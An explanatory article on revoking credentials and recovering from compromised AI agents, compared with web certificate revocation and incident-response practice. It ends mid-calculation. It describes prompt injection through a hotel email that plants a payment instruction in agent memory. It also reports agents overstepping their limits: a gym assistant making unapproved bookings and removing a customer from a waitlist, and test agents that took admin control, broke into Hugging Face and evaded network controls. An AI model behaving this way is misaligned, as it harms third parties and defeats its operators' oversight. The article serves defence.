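# Revocation and recovery for compromised AI agents and failed trust systems

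## What trust an AI agent holds and how it can fail

In computer security, revocation means ending a credential or permission before it expires. A bank revokes a lost card by blocking it, and an employer revokes a login when someone leaves. Recovery means then replacing whatever failed, undoing the damage where possible, and restoring the service. These old practices have become harder with AI agents, which hold credentials much as employees do but act at the speed of software.

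An agent is an AI model with tools, memory and credentials that carries out tasks over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. A large language model plans, a program called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and other software, called the scaffold, connects the model to tools and memory. The feedback matters for revocation because the agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody can list in advance everything that a grant of access will lead to.

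An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent is compromised when its principal can no longer rely on the agent's instructions, memory, tools, credentials or model, whether the cause is an attacker or the agent's own misbehaviour.

### What a travel agent holds

A company might run an AI agent to book travel for its staff. When an employee asks for a two-day trip to Lisbon, the agent reads her calendar, compares flights, pays for one and adds the booking to her calendar. To do this, it needs five things, which differ more than one might expect.

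The agent holds a login token, which is one kind of credential. Credentials are data that prove identity or permission, and they also include keys and certificates. An issuer creates credentials and vouches for them, and a relying party is a service that accepts a credential and acts on it. Here the issuer is the company's login server, and the relying parties are the calendar and the airline's booking service. The usual standard for such tokens is OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes it as a way for people to give an application limited access without giving it their password. If the token is only a reference number, the relying party looks it up with the issuer. If the token contains the permissions themselves and the issuer's signature, the relying party can verify it alone, but a service that never contacts the issuer cannot detect that the issuer has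 withdrawn the token.

The issuer signs tokens with a secret key. Services that trust this key directly, and trust every token because the key signed it, are using the key as a trust anchor. As Hardt notes, many services can rely on one issuer. The agent may also hold a refresh token, which it presents only to the issuer, to get a new login token when the old one expires.

The payment key is cruder than that, just a fixed string of characters. The payment provider is both issuer and relying party, so it checks the string against its own records. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that anyone who has such a key can use it. The provider cannot tell the agent from a thief, or a proper payment from one that a malicious email tricked the agent into making.

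Memory is easy to leave off the inventory because it is not a credential. It consists of notes the agent has written for itself from conversations, emails and web pages, such as that an employee likes an aisle seat or that a hotel wants a bank transfer. No issuer vouches for these notes. In this example, nothing checks them before the agent's own model reads them at the start of the next task, so the model relies on a false note about the hotel's bank account as much as on a true one.

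The agent reaches its calendar, airline and payment tools through connections that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to AI models. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says MCP uses OAuth as its main way of authorising agents. So the tool's server checks the agent much as the airline checks the login token. A gateway, which allows or refuses the agent's calls to a tool, may stand between them. The agent also trusts the tool, since it reads the tool's description and answers, and checking the agent's token does not protect it from what they contain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, warns that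 a tool can use them to send instructions back to the model.

Finally, the travel agent has authorised a helper agent to book hotels, which is called delegation. The login server issues the helper a narrower token at the travel agent's request, and the hotel's website relies on it. What the hotel can check depends on what the token contains. Surapani and colleagues describe helpers whose credentials identify the software but not the user. With such a credential, the hotel knows which program is calling but cannot tell whether any employee asked for a room.

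### Ways of ending that trust, and the gaps between them

At ten past nine the company finds a booking that nobody ordered. The login token is valid until ten. The agent has already sent another request to the airline, the helper has a hotel payment waiting in a queue, and someone may have copied the payment key.

The company could wait for the credentials to expire at the times the issuer set when creating them. Unlike the other methods, expiry works even on credentials that everyone has forgotten, and it would end any token the helper obtained that nobody recorded. But the login token would keep working for another fifty minutes, and the payment key has no expiry date.

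Revocation is meant to close that gap. Under the OAuth standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the issuer invalidates the token immediately, though some servers may receive the update later than others. A bigger problem is that a service that verifies self-contained tokens without contacting the issuer will keep accepting this one until ten o'clock, unless the issuer has a separate channel to it. Some issuers also can revoke only refresh tokens, not login tokens, so the token already in use stays valid. Web certificates have a similar problem, which is why there are published revocation lists and online status responses, the examples given in NIST's *Revoked key notification (RKN)*. Even perfect revocation would not stop the request that the airline has already received. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that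 stopping a submitted request requires the cooperation of the service executing it, and that revocation cannot recall information a recipient already has, such as the passport number the hotel now holds.

Task cancellation asks an agent or a service to stop a job. It might stop the queued hotel payment that revocation misses, but it leaves every credential valid, so the agent, or a thief, can start another job a second later. Cancellation is also only a request. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) observe that neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, treats a cancellation as proof that the underlying work has stopped.

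Suspension is a temporary block that the company can lift after an investigation. NIST's glossary entry *Suspended state* defines it for keys as a state that halts a key's use for a period. Suspension suits Tuesday morning well because nobody yet knows whether the odd booking was a theft or a misread email, and a wrong guess interrupts travel booking for a few hours. Surapani and colleagues make suspension one of four states in an agent's life (registered, active, suspended, retired), so that a company can withdraw an agent's authority without deleting its records. Suspension leaves the key in existence, so if a thief has a copy, it works again when the company lifts the block.

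The company rotates the payment key by issuing a new one and disabling the old, so any copy of the old key stops working. But it then gives the new key to the agent, and if the agent's memory was compromised, the hijacked agent can make payments again. Suspending the agent would have prevented that.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) uses "revocation" broadly, to cover invalidating active credentials, stopping pending automated work and triggering any duty to delete data, all without closing the user's underlying account. That is a sensible target, though no single mechanism above achieves all of it. Invalidating credentials also doesn't necessarily end the principal's legal liability. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revocation ends an agent's actual authority at common law, but a principal who has held the agent out as authorised remains liable to third parties who deal with it in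 good faith and without notice of the revocation. A hotel that took a booking at 9:20 without knowing about the alarm may therefore have a claim to payment.

All these measures except cancellation depend on a relying party being able to find out whether a credential is still good. Suppose the airline checks tokens with the login server and the server is down. The airline fails open if it allows a request it cannot check, and fails closed if it refuses. Failing open keeps the staff travelling, but it lets an attacker who can cut the connection to the login server defeat revocation altogether. Failing closed turns the outage of one server into an outage at every service that depends on it. The Australian Signals Directorate leans towards failing closed, recommending that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. The right setting probably varies with the action, since failing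 open does little harm when an agent looks up flight times but could do much more when it makes a payment. The same guidance describes a similar failure that needs no outage. If a service checks permission once, at start-up, and reuses the answer, an attacker can exploit the stale "allow" after circumstances have changed.

### Five failures behind the same symptom

The unexplained booking could have any of five causes, and the repairs differ.

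The company may have granted trust by mistake, even if the agent and its key both work as intended. For example, it may have hurriedly given the travel agent a payment key that can also pay suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate reports that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, and gives the example of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings.

Trust can also fail when someone steals a credential, for example by copying the agent's payment key from a log file, even though the agent itself is sound. According to the same guidance, keys are most exposed when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly, and a thief who uses a trusted agent's identity can escape detection tools that look for abnormal behaviour.

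An attacker can also hijack the agent without compromising a credential, through prompt injection. For example, a hotel's confirmation email might contain a line directing all future payments to a new account, which the model treats as an instruction. Every check passes, because the token and the key are genuine and the right agent is presenting them. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, in which the agent follows outside text using the user's authority. If the agent has saved the line to memory, the instruction comes back with each new task, even after a restart.

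An AI agent can break trust without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system in August 2026 to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The agency treats the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent reaches its goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. A single press report doesn't show how common this is. Rotating the assistant's credentials would not have helped, because the same model would have received the new ones.

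Lastly, the issuer can fail. An outsider who steals the login server's signing key or breaks its signature algorithm can make tokens that pass every check, for this agent and any other the issuer serves.

| Failure | In the travel example | What the company must withdraw | What it must rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust granted by mistake | The payment key also pays suppliers | The excess permission | The grant, with a narrower scope and a spending limit |
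| Stolen credential | A thief copies the payment key from a log file | The key, and any access the thief obtained with it | A new key, and safer storage for it |
| Agent hijacked through inputs or memory | A hotel's email plants a false payment instruction | The agent's access to tools, the credentials within its reach, and its helper's authority | Memory from before the attack, clean tool connections, then new credentials |
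| Model misbehaves without an attacker | The agent cancels a colleague's seat to free a place | Permission for that kind of action, or the agent's whole authority | The model, its instructions or its limits, with fresh tests |
| Failed issuer | A thief holds the login server's signing key | Relying parties' trust in that key, and every credential that depends on it | A new signing key or issuer, then the credentials |

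Real cases can fall into several rows at once. In a scenario from the six agencies' guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Replacing the tool ends the hijack but leaves the agent with excessive access that another attacker could use.

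### Why an agent is harder to revoke than an ordinary account

Companies have long given programs accounts, for instance to run the monthly payroll. Surapani and colleagues describe such an account as running a stable program against predefined resources, so whoever disables it knows fairly well what will stop. An agent chooses among tools as it runs, and it can gain new abilities while its credentials stay the same. If the server behind the calendar tool adds a function for sending email, the travel agent can send email without anyone having approved it. Developers created 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited in the review.

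The faster a compromised agent acts, the more damage it can do before anyone stops it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. An AI travel agent that makes one booking every twenty seconds would make 150 in the fifty minutes before its login token expires, and people could easily take that long to decide how to respond.

Delegation makes it harder to know what there is to revoke. Agents may create helpers that their operators do not see, and those helpers can together exceed a limit that each one obeys. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent permitted to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one, so the user gets two. Cutting off every helper can also stop legitimate work. The hotel helper may also work for the events team under a separate valid grant, and by the requirements in *VERA* (2026) it should then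 stay active. Other agents may be outside the operator's control. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The company can shut down its own helper but not the hotel chain's agent that took the booking. Standards are still at an early stage, even for the easier cases. In February 2026 Booth and colleagues were asking the public how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, for a project that would at first leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

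Work that an agent starts can also outlive its session. Zhu and Wang describe a shutdown that appears to succeed. The controller receives a successful cancellation, revokes the token and detects that the local process has exited. But a queue at another provider had already accepted a message, and a remote worker can still turn an earlier reservation into an effect, meaning a change outside the agent such as a payment, a sent message or a database write. In the travel company, the hotel payment goes through at noon, after everyone has stopped checking.

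Ordinary software also has queues and timeouts, and the standard remedy is to give each operation a fixed identifier so that a service can recognise and ignore a repeated request. Zhou and Zhang explain why this is less dependable with agents. After a timeout, an agent may plan again, change the details of the request, split it in two or switch to a different tool, and the new attempt no longer carries the old identifier. The airline then treats it as a new order and books the employee a second seat to Lisbon.

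## How web certificates are revoked, and where that fails

Large-scale revocation of credentials has its longest history on the web. These credentials are certificates, which browsers check whenever they open a secure connection. Issuers have spent decades looking for a reliable way to revoke them.

### What a certificate asserts

When an employee opens the airline's booking page, the airline's server sends her browser a certificate. This is a short file in which an issuer, called a certificate authority, states that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. The server proves that it is the named site by using the matching private key, which only the airline should have. The certificate also contains the two dates between which it is valid and the issuer's signature over the whole file, as Geoff Huston explains in APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026).

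Before signing a certificate, the issuer checks that the applicant controls the domain name. It usually checks little else, so a fraudster who registers a convincing name can get a genuine certificate for it.

Browsers come with a set of root certificates that serve as their trust anchors. The set is only a few megabytes and seldom changes, according to *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025). Browser makers can therefore drop an entire issuer in a software update, as they did with the Dutch issuer DigiNotar in 2011. Individual certificates are harder to handle this way because there are so many. In November 2024, Schanck counted over 900 million valid certificates and over 8 million revoked ones, with tens of thousands of new revocations a day.

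An issuer may revoke a certificate because someone has stolen the private key, the issuer made a mistake, or the site has closed. Revocation doesn't change the certificate, so every copy still carries a valid signature. The only sign of revocation is a record that the issuer keeps elsewhere, which has to reach the browser. In principle an issuer could reinstate a certificate by deleting the record, but APNIC warns that issuers must never do this. The owner has to get a new certificate, preferably with a new key.

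### Lists and online checks

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list. Each issuer publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of unexpired certificates it has revoked. The browser finds the list's address in the certificate, downloads the list, verifies its signature, confirms that it is current and looks for the certificate's serial number. The issuer does not learn which site the user is visiting.

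Lists are slow and bulky, however. Huston downloaded one from Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, that was dated April 22, 2026, with the next edition due on May 1. A browser could therefore keep its copy for nine days and miss any new revocation. The list also contained 1,562 serial numbers, though a browser needs to look up only one. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reports in its article *CRLite* that issuers publish about three thousand such lists, totaling 300 megabytes. Browsers generally did not download them during a connection because users would have had to wait.

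With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser asks the issuer about a single certificate instead of checking a list of revoked ones. It sends the certificate's serial number and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Good" means only that the issuer has revoked no certificate with that number, and it may never have issued one. The answer may also be out of date, because the issuer generally takes it from its current list and a browser can reuse it while it remains valid. The example in the APNIC article was valid for seven days.

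Each query is small, but the issuer has to answer all of them. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion a month at its peak in early 2025, or more than 140,000 a second. Mozilla found that a query typically delayed the user's connection by 100 milliseconds. Queries also reduced users' privacy, because the issuer could see which internet address was visiting which site. Browsers usually sent the queries unencrypted, so anyone on the network between the browser and the issuer could see this too. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but Aas points out that a court could compel an issuer to collect it.

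### Why failing open defeats the check

Suppose a thief has copied the private key of the airline's website, and the issuer has revoked the certificate. To use the key, the thief has to get between customers and the real site, for instance by running a free Wi-Fi network at an airport. When a customer connects, the thief's server presents the revoked certificate and proves that it has the key. The browser then sends an OCSP request to the issuer over the same Wi-Fi network, and the thief discards it. The browser gets no answer and, if it fails open, completes the connection.

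A thief whose position on the network lets them use a stolen key can also block the browser's revocation check. If the check fails open, meaning the browser accepts the certificate when it cannot get its status, it catches revoked certificates only when nobody is interfering, and so misses the attack it was meant to stop. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) reports that most browsers nonetheless failed open. APNIC quotes the Google engineer Adam Langley, who called online revocation checking "useless" for this reason, and Google's Chrome has not made OCSP queries since 2012.

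Failing closed would stop the thief, but anyone could then attack an issuer's OCSP server and take down all the sites it had certified.

With stapling, the website's server fetches the signed OCSP answer in advance and sends it with the certificate, so the browser makes no extra request and the issuer no longer sees who visits the site. This takes little work, since the server can reuse one answer for every visitor until it expires. But a thief who has stolen the site's private key will leave the answer off, and a browser that fails open will connect anyway.

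A site owner could narrow that gap with an option called Must-Staple. The issuer wrote into the certificate that browsers must refuse it unless a valid answer came attached, and a thief could not remove that instruction without breaking the signature. The thief could still attach an old "good" answer until it expired, which limited the exposure to days instead of months. However, a server that failed to fetch a fresh answer would lock out its own visitors. Only a very small percentage of Let's Encrypt's customers ever asked for the option, according to its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*. The organisation stopped accepting such requests in May 2025 and switched off its OCSP service on August 6, citing privacy first and running costs second, and now publishes revocations only as lists.

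### Lists small enough to send to every browser

A browser maker can collect the revocation lists itself and send browsers a condensed version, which avoids both large downloads and online checks that are easy to block. Chrome does this with CRLSets, which Mozilla estimates include about 35,000 of four million revocations, or 1 percent, in a 600-kilobyte file. In 2024 Chrome began adding certificates whose owners had reported a compromised key, and one of its engineers said that browsers should block these within 24 to 48 hours. This selection is weak because it relies on the stated reasons for revocation. About half of all revocations come without a reason, and Mozilla suspects that some owners leave it out to avoid drawing attention to a security problem.

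*CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) proposed sending browsers every revocation in compressed form. The compression works because issuers record their certificates in public Certificate Transparency logs. Mozilla can therefore list nearly all valid certificates as well as the revoked ones, and build a file that correctly identifies whether each listed certificate has been revoked.

Schanck designed the version that Firefox now uses, called Clubcards. Its first layer is a filter that flags every revoked certificate and wrongly flags a fraction 2^−k of the valid ones. A larger k reduces these errors but makes the filter bigger, and the best choice is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of valid to revoked certificates. If about one certificate in a hundred has been revoked, k is 6 and the filter wrongly flags one valid certificate in 64. Mozilla can find all these errors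 in advance by testing every known certificate. The second layer then uses about one bit per flagged certificate to record whether it is actually revoked.

If r revocations fall at random among n certificates, such a file needs on average at least about n·H(r/n) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). For the 903 million certificates and 8.7 million revocations that Mozilla's system recorded on October 31, 2024, this limit is about 8.8 megabytes. Schanck's file took 7.0 megabytes. It could be smaller than the limit because revocations are not random, and some issuers revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others. Encoding each issuer's revocations separately lowers the limit to 6.3 megabytes.

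Firefox has used this system by default on desktop computers since version 137. Users download about 300 kilobytes a day, with updates every 12 hours. The browser looks up each certificate on the user's own machine, so neither Mozilla nor the issuer learns anything about the visit. Schanck estimates that updating every six hours would take 493 kilobytes per user per day, compared with 279 for every 12 hours and 150 for every two days. The thief at the airport can no longer block the check, because the browser already has the revocation data. To hide the revocation from a customer, the thief would have to have blocked Firefox's updates ever since the issuer revoked the certificate.

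Schanck found that the new system handled 93 percent of checks in a test version of Firefox. Another 5 percent involved certificates missing from the file, probably because they were very new or came from private issuers, and 2 percent came from users who had not downloaded the file. Mass revocations are also a problem, because H(p) is largest when p is one half. If an issuer suddenly revoked half its certificates, the file would grow sharply just when everyone needed it.

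A small experiment in 2026 is harder to reconcile with Mozilla's account. On April 21 Huston obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt for a test site, revoked it a few hours later and confirmed that it was on the issuer's list. Forty-eight hours after that, Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still opened the site. Chrome's result is unsurprising because it includes so few revocations, but Firefox should have blocked the site by then. Its system leaves out a certificate until a waiting period for the public log has passed, typically 24 hours, and the next update may take another 12, for a total of up to 36 hours. One test of one certificate doesn't overturn Mozilla's figures, but Huston could not work out what a site owner would have to do to get a revocation into the browsers.

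### Heartbleed

All of this assumes that somebody asks for the revocation. Heartbleed tested that assumption in April 2014. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software on a large share of web servers, that let an attacker read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. Most server logs would have shown no trace of the theft (Mutton, 2014, *Certificate revocation*), so owners had to assume their keys had been stolen. After fixing the software, they needed to generate a new key, get a new certificate for it, and have the issuer revoke the old one.

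Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates*, published at least three weeks after Heartbleed became public, reported that only 14 percent of affected sites had completed all three steps of changing the key, replacing the certificate and revoking the old one. That figure included sites whose old certificates had expired. Nearly 57 percent had neither replaced nor revoked anything. Another 21 percent had a new key and certificate but had not revoked the old certificate, so a thief with the old key could keep impersonating them until that certificate expired.

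The remaining sites had reused the old key in the new certificate. Some 5 percent did this and revoked the old certificate, and 2 percent did it without revoking. Netcraft considers the 5 percent the most dangerous group, because their administrators probably believed they had fixed the problem. When Quebec's automobile insurance agency replaced a certificate, the issuer revoked the old one, recording "key compromise" as the reason, then signed the new one for the same key. Issuers could have prevented such mistakes by refusing any key that appeared in a revoked certificate, but most apparently did not check for this.

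Some of the inaction was understandable. Nobody knew how many keys attackers had taken, and replacing a certificate usually meant filling in forms and waiting for a person at the issuer. Revocations even fell at weekends. Owners and issuers revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the first week, but Mutton found that the major browsers' checks could still leave users open to impersonation. Distributing the revocation lists also became expensive. Schanck cites an estimate by the internet company Cloudflare that the revocations added $400,000 to one issuer's monthly bandwidth bill.

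### The 24-hour rule and DigiCert

The CA/Browser Forum, in which issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, requires issuers to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as a stolen key or an unreliable check of who controls a domain. For lesser faults, such as inaccurate information in the certificate, the limit is five days. These deadlines apply only to the issuer, and browsers still have to learn of the revocation by the routes above.

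In July 2024 the issuer DigiCert had to apply the 24-hour rule to 83,267 certificates at once because of a missing underscore. Customers could prove control of a domain by adding a record to it under a random name that DigiCert supplied. One version of this method required the name to begin with an underscore, so that it could never match the name of a real site (DigiCert, 2024). Part of DigiCert's system had left out the underscore since August 2019. The random names were so long that a match was practically impossible, but the rule made no exception for that.

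DigiCert announced the fault at 02:17 UTC on July 29, according to the company's public incident report (Rowley, 2024). It needed another twenty hours to identify the certificates and email the 6,807 customers, partly because only one team could query the database and that team was not readily available. DigiCert counted its 24-hour deadline from 22:36, when it had the list.

Many customers did not see the email in time, and some took it for phishing. The next day one customer, Alegeus Technologies, asked a federal court in Utah to stop the revocation, and the court granted a temporary restraining order before DigiCert could respond. The order covered only Alegeus's websites, for at most seven days. Other customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, were also warning of outages. Fifty-one minutes after the court's decision, DigiCert postponed the revocation to August 3 for everyone.

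DigiCert extended the delay to all customers because it could not tell which ones needed it. It had been refusing all requests for more time, so it had kept no record of which customers had a serious reason. After it made one exception, so many customers claimed exceptional circumstances that reviewing their claims would have taken longer than the extension. DigiCert revoked the last of the web certificates on August 3, just under five days after the revocation period began. This was within the longer of the two revocation deadlines, but the shorter one applied.

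Chrome's representatives said they had no authority to grant exceptions and left DigiCert to weigh the risks. In the public discussion of Rowley's report, one participant argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and told customers afterwards, which would have left no time for a court order. Another wanted DigiCert to ban any customer who went to court. DigiCert replied that it could not restrict people's right to use the legal system. A member of Chrome's team made a more promising suggestion to check each domain by several independent methods at the outset, so that a fault in one would not invalidate the certificate.

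The delay probably harmed nobody, because harm would have required an unlikely coincidence. If 83,267 keys had been stolen instead, the same delay would have given the thieves four more days to use them. DigiCert blamed a lack of automation, since most affected customers still replaced certificates by hand. It committed to only one remedy, a feature that lets an issuer tell customers' software to renew certificates early. Critics pointed out that this would not help customers without such software.

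### Shorter lives

Letting certificates expire sooner can make them less dangerous if revocation is unreliable. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. According to the summary in Wilson (2025), *Voting Period Begins*, the ballot also cuts how long an issuer may rely on an earlier check of a domain, from 398 days to 10. The cuts are staged, and under the schedule in DigiCert's *TLS SSL certificate validity*, the maximum lifetime has been 200 days since March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days on March 15, 2027 and to 47 on March 15, 2029.

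Of the 30 issuers that took part, 25 voted in favour (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained. In a statement reproduced in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, TWCA called the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic and warned that sites unable to automate might give up encryption.

Let's Encrypt has gone further by already letting any customer choose a certificate that lasts 160 hours, just over six days. Its default was still 90 days in July 2026, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, but it will also lower its maximum to 45 days by February 2028. The industry's rules exempt short-lived certificates from the 24-hour revocation requirement. This is reasonable, since a browser might keep an old revocation list for nine days, and a six-day certificate would expire before then.

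APNIC is sceptical of the 47-day limit. Attackers work in minutes, so cutting a certificate's lifetime from 90 days to 45 hardly hinders them, and an attacker who has broken into a site may be able to get a new certificate for it under a different key. The objection is fair if the goal is to stop an attack in progress, but shorter lifetimes do limit the damage when revocation fails. They also push organisations to automate, since few will replace certificates by hand every six weeks, and automation lets them respond faster to an emergency like DigiCert's. However, shorter lifetimes make sites more dependent on the issuer. A week's outage at the issuer would affect few sites with year-long certificates but would take down every site using six-day ones.

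### What carries over to agents

Much of this also applies to the travel agent's login token. If the airline received a list of revoked tokens in advance, it would not have to choose between failing open and failing closed. One company's list would be much shorter than the web's, but updates would need to arrive much faster. Firefox updates its list every twelve hours, and in that time an agent making one booking every twenty seconds could make 2,160 bookings.

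If a company replaces a stolen login token but leaves the stolen refresh token working, the thief can use the refresh token to get another login token. This repeats the mistake made after Heartbleed of replacing a certificate but keeping its key. An operator that needs twenty hours to find out which agents hold a faulty credential, as DigiCert did with its certificates, leaves that credential valid for at least that long.

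The web's practice of never reinstating a revoked certificate fits agents less well. A website can install a new certificate and carry on as before, so its owner loses little if the alarm was false. After a false alarm about an agent, the company will want it to resume with its memory and unfinished tasks intact, which is possible if the agent was only suspended.

The biggest difference is that a certificate binds a name to a key but is not evidence of how the key's holder behaves. Once the airline has a new key and certificate, and the issuer has revoked the old one, the certificate problem is solved. A hijacked agent still passes every check of its name and key, and automatic renewal, the web's best remedy, would keep giving it new credentials. Short-lived tokens can stop a misbehaving agent only if the issuer has a way to learn of the misbehaviour and refuses the next renewal.

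## Preparing to revoke, and deciding when

Refusing to issue an agent's next token takes seconds, but deciding to do so can take much longer. A company can settle in advance what an agent can reach, who may stop it, and how sure the company needs to be that an alarm is real before acting.

### An inventory that includes agents

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3, 2025) is a general guide to handling security incidents. It recommends automatically updated inventories of software, systems and suppliers' services, and a record of how these depend on one another. It leaves the details of stopping any particular system to others, because NIST believes such procedures now change too often for one static publication.

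The inventories that incident responders use often omit agents' credentials. AWS (2026), whose response team helps cloud customers during incidents, reports that AI systems create service accounts, keys and trust relationships between agents that never appear in these inventories. When an unlisted account, key or trust relationship is compromised, responders cannot tell how far the damage could spread.

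For the travel agent, a useful entry would list the agent's owner, each credential with its issuer and expiry time, the hotel helper, and every service that either agent can reach. It should also record where the agent keeps its memory, since an investigator will want a copy. Without this entry, the company might revoke the login token but forget the payment key, which never expires.

CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) is more specific about agents. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group whose contributors include Google and Amazon staff. The registry described in the paper records each agent's identifier and version, the identities and certificates it may use, its owner, its risk rating and its state (active, revoked or deprecated). It has no field for an agent's helper agents or the services it can reach. CoSAI expects responders to reconstruct delegations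 from logs, where a shared identifier links the events in one workflow. Responders would have to search these logs during an emergency, and the logs would not show services that an agent could use but hasn't yet.

CoSAI also tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts, yet one of its patterns has a "crew" of cooperating agents share a service account. If the travel agent and its helper shared an account, revoking that account would stop both.

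VentureBeat suggests testing readiness by checking whether the registry can return the number of agents, their owners and their connections within 60 seconds of an auditor's question.

### Who may stop an agent, and by what route

NIST recommends that a company's incident policy state which roles may disconnect or shut down systems. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while an engineer carries out the work and the company consults its lawyers. This process is reasonable for a model serving thousands of customers but slow for a single agent. The travel agent's owner, and whoever is on call at night, should each be able to suspend it without asking anyone. Restoring it should need more approval, because restoring it by mistake could send money to a thief, which is worse than interrupting bookings.

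That person also needs a way to act that does not depend on the compromised system. If the company stops its agents through an administration page behind its login server, a thief who has the server's signing key can sign in to the same page and undo the stop. An agent that can read the staff chat can read the responders' plans there. The company therefore needs separate accounts for the gateway, a way to disconnect the agent from outside, and emergency phone numbers stored elsewhere. NIST similarly advises keeping procedures ready for urgent work such as redeploying the main authentication system.

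Some of the controls needed to revoke access belong to other companies. For example, only the payment provider can make its service refuse the payment key. NIST recommends that contracts define a supplier's authority to act during an incident, including whether it may deactivate a service immediately.

The gateway can also fail. CoSAI says gateways for highly capable agents must then fail closed, with a planned fallback such as human approval or halting the agent. The travel company's fallback might be an employee with a company credit card. A good fallback also makes a false alarm less disruptive, so the company can stop the agent on weaker evidence.

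CoSAI's framework recommends discussing an invented incident every quarter and running separate hands-on drills to test containment and measure response times. NIST would include critical suppliers in such exercises. A useful drill for the travel company would start with an announcement that someone has hijacked the agent, and end only when the airline, the hotel and the payment provider have each refused a test request. It might reveal that only one employee knows how to reach the payment provider at night, the kind of gap DigiCert found only during a real emergency.

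There is little other guidance on agents. For containing a compromised agent, the framework's table lists only disabling its tools, strengthening authorisation and checking for excess privileges. NIST is preparing "overlays", sets of security controls for AI systems, and proposes to cover single agents and groups of them. But the overlays assume that account management and incident response are already in place, according to Digital Health Insights, and agents cause difficulty in those areas. The paper in which Booth and colleagues asked how to revoke agents' keys drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a November talk on NIST's next steps.

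The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications. In its guide to the list, the security company Teleport recommends keeping inventories of components and having kill switches that can revoke access across deployments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* distinguishes cases that call for investigation from those that call for immediate intervention. Responders cannot determine from a list of risks which kind of case an alarm is, because that depends on how likely a compromise is and how much harm would come from intervening needlessly or too late.

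### Investigating first or stopping at once

NIST advises weighing quick recovery against the value of observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. Some organisations redirect an attacker into an isolated copy of their systems to watch what happens. NIST warns that deliberate delay is dangerous because the attacker could gain more access or reach other systems. It advises consulting lawyers first.

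Stopping an agent abruptly can destroy evidence, which is one reason to wait. Some of the text the model was working from may exist only in the running program. Investigators cannot reliably recreate it by repeating the session because, as CoSAI's framework notes, a model generally gives different outputs even for the same input. The framework therefore recommends making forensic copies before containment. But if copying takes ten minutes, an agent making 20 writes a minute will make 200 more before it is contained. The company can avoid much of this conflict by blocking the agent's calls at the gateway and leaving its program running while investigators copy the memory.

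An operator can stop an agent and still preserve evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. It took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials on the same day. This account comes from OpenAI's technical report on an incident later that month, in which AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Continuous logging outside the agent also reduces how much evidence stopping it can destroy. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and CrowdStrike, proposed a reporting scheme that would require participants to preserve detailed records of agent incidents.

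Stopping an agent may also warn the attacker, who can erase traces or switch to another stolen credential. This is a reason to wait if the attacker probably has several ways in and the company has found only one. The agent can also react to a block, because the model receives the refusal as the result of its last action. In OpenAI's case, an agent found a way around network controls that had denied it internet access. Blocking one tool while leaving the others open is therefore risky.

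### The probability at which stopping is cheaper

Suppose an alarm goes off while the travel agent is making 20 writes (changes such as bookings and payments) a minute. An investigation will take 30 minutes, during which the agent would make 600 writes. Assume a compromised agent does an average of $10 of damage per write, counting harmless writes, and that suspending an uncompromised agent costs a fixed $2,000 in lost bookings and staff time.

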